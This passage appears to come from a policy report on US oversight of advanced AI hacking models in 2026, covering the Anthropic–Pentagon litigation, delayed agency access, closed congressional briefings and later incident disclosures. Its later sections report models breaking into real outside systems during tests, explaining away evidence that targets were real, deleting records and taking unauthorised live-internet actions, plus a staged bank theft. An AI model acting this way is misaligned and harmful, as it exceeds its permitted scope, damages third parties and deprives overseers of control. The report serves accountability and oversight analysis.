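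The government had warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it, or see the department's prompts. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update, but the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Lin also pointed to the talks about Mythos, and wrote that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work so closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

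The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite conclusion about the second law. On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

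The majority's argument is more convincing than the fear of sabotage, because a commander needs to know what a tool will refuse to do. But it is a better reason to choose another supplier for those operations, which Lin's ruling also allows, than to treat the company as a saboteur.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December.

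Until that changes, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its supply chain under one law, while the California ruling stops civilian agencies from enforcing Trump's ban. Congress could settle part of the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing, mentions language in a defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

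### Access without instructions

In April the White House budget office told Cabinet departments that it was setting up safeguards so agencies could use a modified version of Mythos. It promised more details "in the coming weeks", according to *White House Moves to Deploy Mythos Amid Legal Feud With Anthropic*.

By June many agencies were still waiting. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that senior federal technology officials were frustrated. Some wanted to know why they had no access, and others how they should use the model to scan their networks. One person complained of a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. Another said nobody had briefed them. Most of the criticism was aimed at Cairncross's office, which did not comment. Anthropic had ended up briefing federal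 technology chiefs itself in early May.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, according to a US official and a second unnamed person cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. That was about nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model, and roughly when the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The official said the White House had still not told CISA how to use Mythos Preview.

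CISA already had plenty of work that the model might help with. Andersen said in June that the agency was planning a binding directive that would require civilian agencies to deal with their most urgent risks first. AI-enabled attacks were part of the reason. Trump had also just given CISA several new jobs.

### The June order on early testing

Those jobs came from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump signed on 2 June. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance for protecting civilian agencies and for helping local bodies such as utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The Treasury, with help from CISA and the NSA, was to set up a clearinghouse to check reported flaws, keep groups from searching the same software and help decide which patches should come first.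 That is a sensible response to the backlog of unpatched flaws, but checking reports takes skilled people, and CISA had lost many of its skilled staff.

The order also created a voluntary way for the government to test new models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design it and a secret set of tests for hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA's director and White House officials. A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and the two could choose trusted partners to receive it early.

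The order places the 30-day review before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though many news reports described it as a month's review before public release. For Mythos Preview, the review would have ended before the Project Glasswing partners got access on 7 April. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so a full review could have been completed without delaying the launch. The order is less clear about a model that goes straight to the public, as GPT-5.5 did.

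The order does not mention CAISI, the government's existing testing centre. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the standards institute that houses CAISI, and Davis Wright Tremaine expected the new process to draw on CAISI's evaluations. But the order gave the central decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency that knows a great deal about hacking. The NSA does not usually publish what it learns, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how well the tests work.

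Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order because of concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A legal analysis on Mondaq noted that officials had considered a 90-day review. The final order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, unlike some of the bills in Congress. The Mondaq analysis nevertheless suggested that taking part could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

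### The directive on foreign nationals

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the administration used what Defense One called an export control mechanism to require Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, Finley reported. A company that sells a model online can often tell which country a customer is in, but it usually doesn't know the citizenship of everyone who uses the model at an American company.

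Anthropic said the potential security issue raised by the government did not justify the directive. More than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift it. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that taking the best defensive tools away without a good reason was dangerous. If other models were nearly as good, banning these two would not keep the ability from foreign attackers for long, but defenders would also lose less because they could switch to the other models.

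The directive covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, the older model that CISA had just received. It was still in force on 23 June, but the shutdown was temporary. By August Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to more defenders through other companies' security products.

### Whether agencies should have had the model sooner

Federal technology officials had a strong case for early access. Their networks hold employee records and government emails that foreign hackers have sought for years. Private companies were already using Mythos Preview to check their own systems, and suppliers' patches would not fix weaknesses in software that agencies had written themselves.

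One of the people who spoke to Defense One was more cautious, saying the model was "not some magical silver bullet". Agencies would have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it, and some were better prepared for that than others. This person also said that Cairncross's office had pushed for wider access in some cases. Wider access creates more opportunities for leaks, and outsiders had already got in through a contractor's environment. In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026).

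These are good reasons to write rules before handing out the model, and a short delay to write them would have been reasonable. But CISA waited nine weeks and then received the model without the rules, so the wait seems to have achieved little.

The harm from the delay is harder to measure. Attackers probably had an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview after about seven months, and CISA had no access for the first two. None of the people who complained to Defense One pointed to a break-in that earlier access would have prevented. Agencies could have done some of the same work with other models, and several technology chiefs were already arranging to get vulnerability reports sooner and install patches faster. But the intelligence agencies' test found flaws within hours, so a civilian agency might have learned something useful in its first week.

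To measure the effect of the delay, investigators would need to know which flaws CISA and other agencies found once they had the model, when those flaws were introduced, and whether anyone had exploited them between April and June. Agencies could give Congress those dates privately without publishing the flaws.

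## How much private briefings can tell Congress

Members of Congress learned a good deal about the new hacking models in private, at sessions like the April briefings for committee staff. There are sound reasons to keep such sessions private. Nearly all the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched in April, so describing them at a public hearing would have helped attackers. The same goes for weaknesses in a model's safeguards and for classified information. Privacy also lets members ask basic questions without embarrassment, and many seem to need to. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in June that "95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on" with AI, according to The News International's *It's scary* (2026), which relayed an interview he gave to Punchbowl News.

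Private briefings also have clear drawbacks. The company chooses which model to show and which task to give it. Nobody outside the room can check afterwards what its staff said, and a member who misses the session has to rely on someone else's memory of it. In December 2025, Logan Graham of Anthropic testified at a public hearing announced by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), and anyone can read the transcript. He briefed the same committee privately in May 2026, and what he said is known only from a few people's summaries.

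### The demonstration on 13 May

On 13 May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos Preview live to members of the committee behind closed doors. Graham led the demonstration with Josh Tilstra, who works on the company's national security programmes, according to a report in The Hill that CyberScoop cited. A committee aide who attended said members saw how the model finds software vulnerabilities and reasons about them. In Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, the aide called the session one of the first live demonstrations to Congress.

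A second person familiar with the session said members asked whether the federal government was using the model, where CISA stood, and whether the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation was getting in the way. They also discussed keeping advanced chips from China, preserving the American lead in computing power, safeguards, and what such models mean for state and local governments and for poorly funded services such as water systems.

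These were sensible questions, and the one about CISA was timely. The aide argued afterward that civilian cyber defenders needed responsible access to the best American models, and CISA got full access to Mythos Preview about a month later. The session may have helped, though no public evidence connects the two. None of the reported questions concerned how often the model failed or how securely Anthropic ran its own hacking tests. Members may have asked about both, since the reported questions come from two people's summaries rather than a transcript.

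Three of the committee's most important members missed the demonstration. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's senior Democrat, told CyberScoop he had been unable to attend. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, had a scheduling conflict. Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had other commitments, and her office said staff would brief her. Three weeks later, Ogles and Ramirez led the public hearing on AI security without having seen the demonstration.

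James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat on the committee, said the briefing "made clear that we have entered a new era of cyber threats" (Nickel and Miller, 2026, *New era of cyber threats*). He may be right, but his statement doesn't show what he saw that persuaded him.

### A staged attack on a bank

Garbarino gave a more vivid account in June. He said Anthropic had told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. The model did so, then found and repaired the same flaw. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," he said. The News International did not date the demonstration, so he may have been describing the May session.

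A demonstration like this can show that something is possible. If the model really worked without help, members watched it take an instruction and carry out a theft. That would show it can do more than find flaws or list suspected bugs.

A single successful demonstration can't establish how often the model succeeds. By the method used earlier for the UK AISI's tests, one success in one attempt fits any true success rate from about 3% to 100%. That range assumes the company didn't pick a task it already knew the model could do, but any sensible presenter would pick one. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a company that tries it five times beforehand has an 83% chance of getting at least one success to record and show. A live demonstration makes this harder, but the company can still rehearse until it finds a task the model completes nearly every time.

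In his account, Garbarino also did not say what kind of banking system it was. It was presumably a practice system, and the result would mean much more if that system had the protections of a real bank, such as software that flags odd withdrawals and staff who can stop a payment. The repair is even harder to judge, because a model that has just exploited a flaw has already located it, and a real bank would have to test any change before using it with customers' money.

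A single demonstration can mislead viewers about a model's abilities. In the UK AISI's first test of Mythos Preview on a simulated network, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A member of Congress who watched only one attempt would have overestimated or underestimated the model, depending on whether that attempt succeeded. The institute published the results of all ten attempts, so readers can see how often the model succeeded.

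Members could learn more in a private session by asking how many times the company ran the task beforehand, whether a model already on sale can do the same thing, and whether any person or system was watching the target for intruders. Asking about models already on sale would have been especially useful in the spring, because much of the dispute was about whether Mythos Preview could do things that cheaper models could not.

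Garbarino seems to have left with a strong sense of urgency but little idea of what to do. "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is," he said. Still, he praised President Trump's June executive order and supported the AI bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted.

### How a claim about classified systems changed

The most alarming claim about Mythos Preview came from a private government briefing. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Politico in the spring that General Joshua Rudd had briefed him and the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, on the model. Rudd heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner gave no details at the time.

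At a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June, he said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and had taken hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to Rudd.

Twelve days later, a US official gave the Associated Press a narrower version. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive government systems, and it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time.

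The two accounts agree about the hours but differ about nearly everything else. Finding a possible flaw is different from breaking into a network, and this model had found remote flaws in Linux that it could not exploit. The government's response depends on which happened. Officials should repair newly found flaws in order of urgency, but if a model has broken into nearly every secret network, they must consider that somebody else may have done so too.

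The official's phrase "within that time" leaves open whether the model exploited the flaws later, and Finley doesn't report how many systems the model searched. An official speaking anonymously about the government's most sensitive networks also has a reason to sound reassuring.

Perhaps Rudd said "broke into" and meant it loosely, or Warner shortened a longer explanation, or the official played down a worse result. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell which is true. The safest conclusion is the one both accounts support, that the model found weaknesses in important classified systems very quickly, which is serious in itself. Someone who had heard only the hearing would believe the much stronger claim that the model broke into those systems, even though Warner was far better placed than most people to get it right.

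### Break-ins that came to light later

In the second half of the year, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests or training. The table lists the main cases, mostly from the companies' own accounts.

| Target | Models involved | When it happened | When the company found it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or more outside parties | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September |
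| Three outside organisations | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic research model | April or later | 24 July | To those affected from 27 July; to the public on 30 July |
| Australian government websites | OpenAI models in internal use | June | By 12 August | To the government on 10 September |
| Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI prototype | July | July | 21 July |

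The companies do not name Mythos Preview or GPT-5.4-Cyber, the main models in the April briefings, in their accounts of these cases. The models involved ran without some or all of the safeguards used in the versions on sale. These break-ins began inside the companies' own work, whereas members' questions in May about releasing models safely concerned customers.

When Anthropic gave its demonstration on 13 May, at least two of its four break-ins had already happened, one in January and one or more in April. However frank Graham and Tilstra were, they could not have told the committee about them, because the company did not know about any of the break-ins. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review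 of 141,006 test runs that turned up three cases within a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either.

Public disclosure can also prompt other companies to check their own records. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published what happened. OpenAI found the Australian breach during its own review after the same incident. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had told only a congressional committee in confidence, Anthropic would have had much less reason to look.

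Ogles and Ramirez wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 31 July. Their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted, raised concerns that OpenAI's controls had not held and that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They cited a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not noticed the activity for a week. OpenAI (2026) says that its security team discovered its models' activity internally, but also that Hugging Face, the victim, had already detected and stopped it by the time the two companies' teams connected.

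The letter called for better ways to secure test environments and for more openness "to engender public trust", but its specific request was for another briefing. It listed no questions for OpenAI to answer in writing and set no date. It was addressed only to OpenAI, although Anthropic had disclosed its three break-ins the day before.

### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

An early briefing can also pass on an explanation that turns out to be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It said it had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, so they "arguably reasonably" treated real systems as part of the exercise. The company was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real.

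In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and took most of this back. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning and should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. It now judged that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly kept going with their tasks. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, because when researchers reran it from points in the same episode, it carried on with the attack more often than not. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July.

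Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. Researchers edited the record of its case to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then reran it. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar situation, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic added that the models had stayed within the tasks they were given and had not tried to hide what they did.

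Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, and it had warned in July that its account might change. But if its staff had briefed a committee in early August, members would have heard that a badly configured test had misled the models, and they might have written a law about test configuration. Readers of the public account could compare the two versions, while people who had heard the first one in a closed room would have depended on someone to tell them about the correction.

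OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks that the agents were targeting the site. If that is right, people at OpenAI knew and the company kept it from the public, and better monitoring would not have changed that.

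### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June, early on the 19th in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency in charge, that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

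OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read the email until the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and national cyber officials.

The email came 84 days after the breach. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The company has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its first findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026).

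In September, Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny relayed. Altman may not have known about it, though his security team had known for weeks. Either way, the government learned nothing from this private meeting about the incident that concerned it most.

Australia's parliament got more from OpenAI by asking in public. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the breaches and the company's response to them. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and promised that the company would report future incidents immediately. Pearlman (2026) observed in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman's absence spared the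 company some of the attention. Des Viranna, a consultant interviewed in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, welcomed Kwon's promise but pointed out that the company's promises came "only when a parliament asked for them".

In November, the government released almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages at a senator's request. They let outsiders follow the response almost hour by hour, including the parts that embarrass the government. No comparable record exists for any of the private sessions in Washington.

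### The cryptography warnings

Secrecy had a much clearer purpose in a case that became public in December. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some of the mathematics behind internet encryption is weaker than people had thought. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it depends on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

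A company can often patch a faulty program in days, but a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method affects every program that relies on it. Fixing it means replacing the method, which can take large organisations years. Replacements already exist, known as post-quantum cryptography because they were designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say that these use different mathematics without the same weaknesses. Publishing the details of the weaknesses now would help attackers long before most users could switch.

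The government could also act on what it heard and tell the public what to do without revealing how to exploit the weaknesses disclosed to it. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The three offices saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new methods. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

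The announcement went badly. Two days before it, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. To people who didn't follow the field closely, the government seemed to be urging them to adopt the systems an AI had just attacked. The joint statement explained three days later that the two sets of findings were unrelated. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that in the meantime cryptocurrencies fell sharply and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

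The companies have good reason to withhold their methods, but they are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check the statement's use of "promptly". The statement also mentions only "the US government", not Congress, so it is unclear whether the committees that oversee these agencies learned of the discoveries before the public did.

### What reporting duties and outside tests would add

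The voluntary briefings did some good. Members of a committee that oversees CISA saw a restricted model at work about five weeks after its announcement, and asked about the agency's lack of access while there was still time to address it. The cryptography case went further, because the companies gave officials specific information they could act on. Voluntary disclosure can also be fast. Anthropic began telling the affected organisations three days after it identified its first break-ins, and told the public three days later, though no federal law on AI incidents required it to.

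But a company can be quick in one case and slow in the next. OpenAI was quick with the German wiki and slow with Australia. A legal duty to report, which several of the bills in Congress would create, would mainly help in the slow cases. If a law had given OpenAI three days from discovery to tell Services Australia, the notice would have arrived by 15 August, at least 26 days sooner than it did. A law could also name the office that must receive such reports, so they don't sit unread in a public inbox.

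The other 55 days would be harder to eliminate, because a deadline that starts at discovery does not make companies find breaches sooner. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January breach. To shorten that delay, a law would have to require companies to monitor their tests as they run, or at least to search the records regularly. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records, so a search on this scale is feasible for a large developer. It found no further cases as serious as the four it had reported.

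Outside review can uncover things that a company misses. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which had agreed to investigate but had not properly begun. OpenAI has also asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models behaved in the Hugging Face incident and to publish the findings.

Government testers can publish their findings without waiting for an invitation. On 4 August the UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged. The institute also publishes success rates, which a demonstration leaves out. The tests that Trump's June order set up could give Congress the same kind of information, but they are secret and voluntary for companies,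 so members would have to ask the NSA for the results.

More testing also brings more risk. The UK AISI's incident happened in a government test, and Anthropic's three earlier-reported cases happened in environments that Irregular, an outside testing company, helped run. Any law that requires independent tests should therefore require testers to keep the models contained and to report any containment failures.

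Committees will still need private sessions to discuss unpatched flaws, but they could keep better records of those sessions. A stenographer with a security clearance could transcribe the company's statements, and the committee could publish the transcript, without the technical details, once patches are available. If the committee had done this on 13 May, Thompson, Ogles and Ramirez could have read the transcript the next morning, and the public could now compare what Anthropic said that day about its testing with what it found in July.
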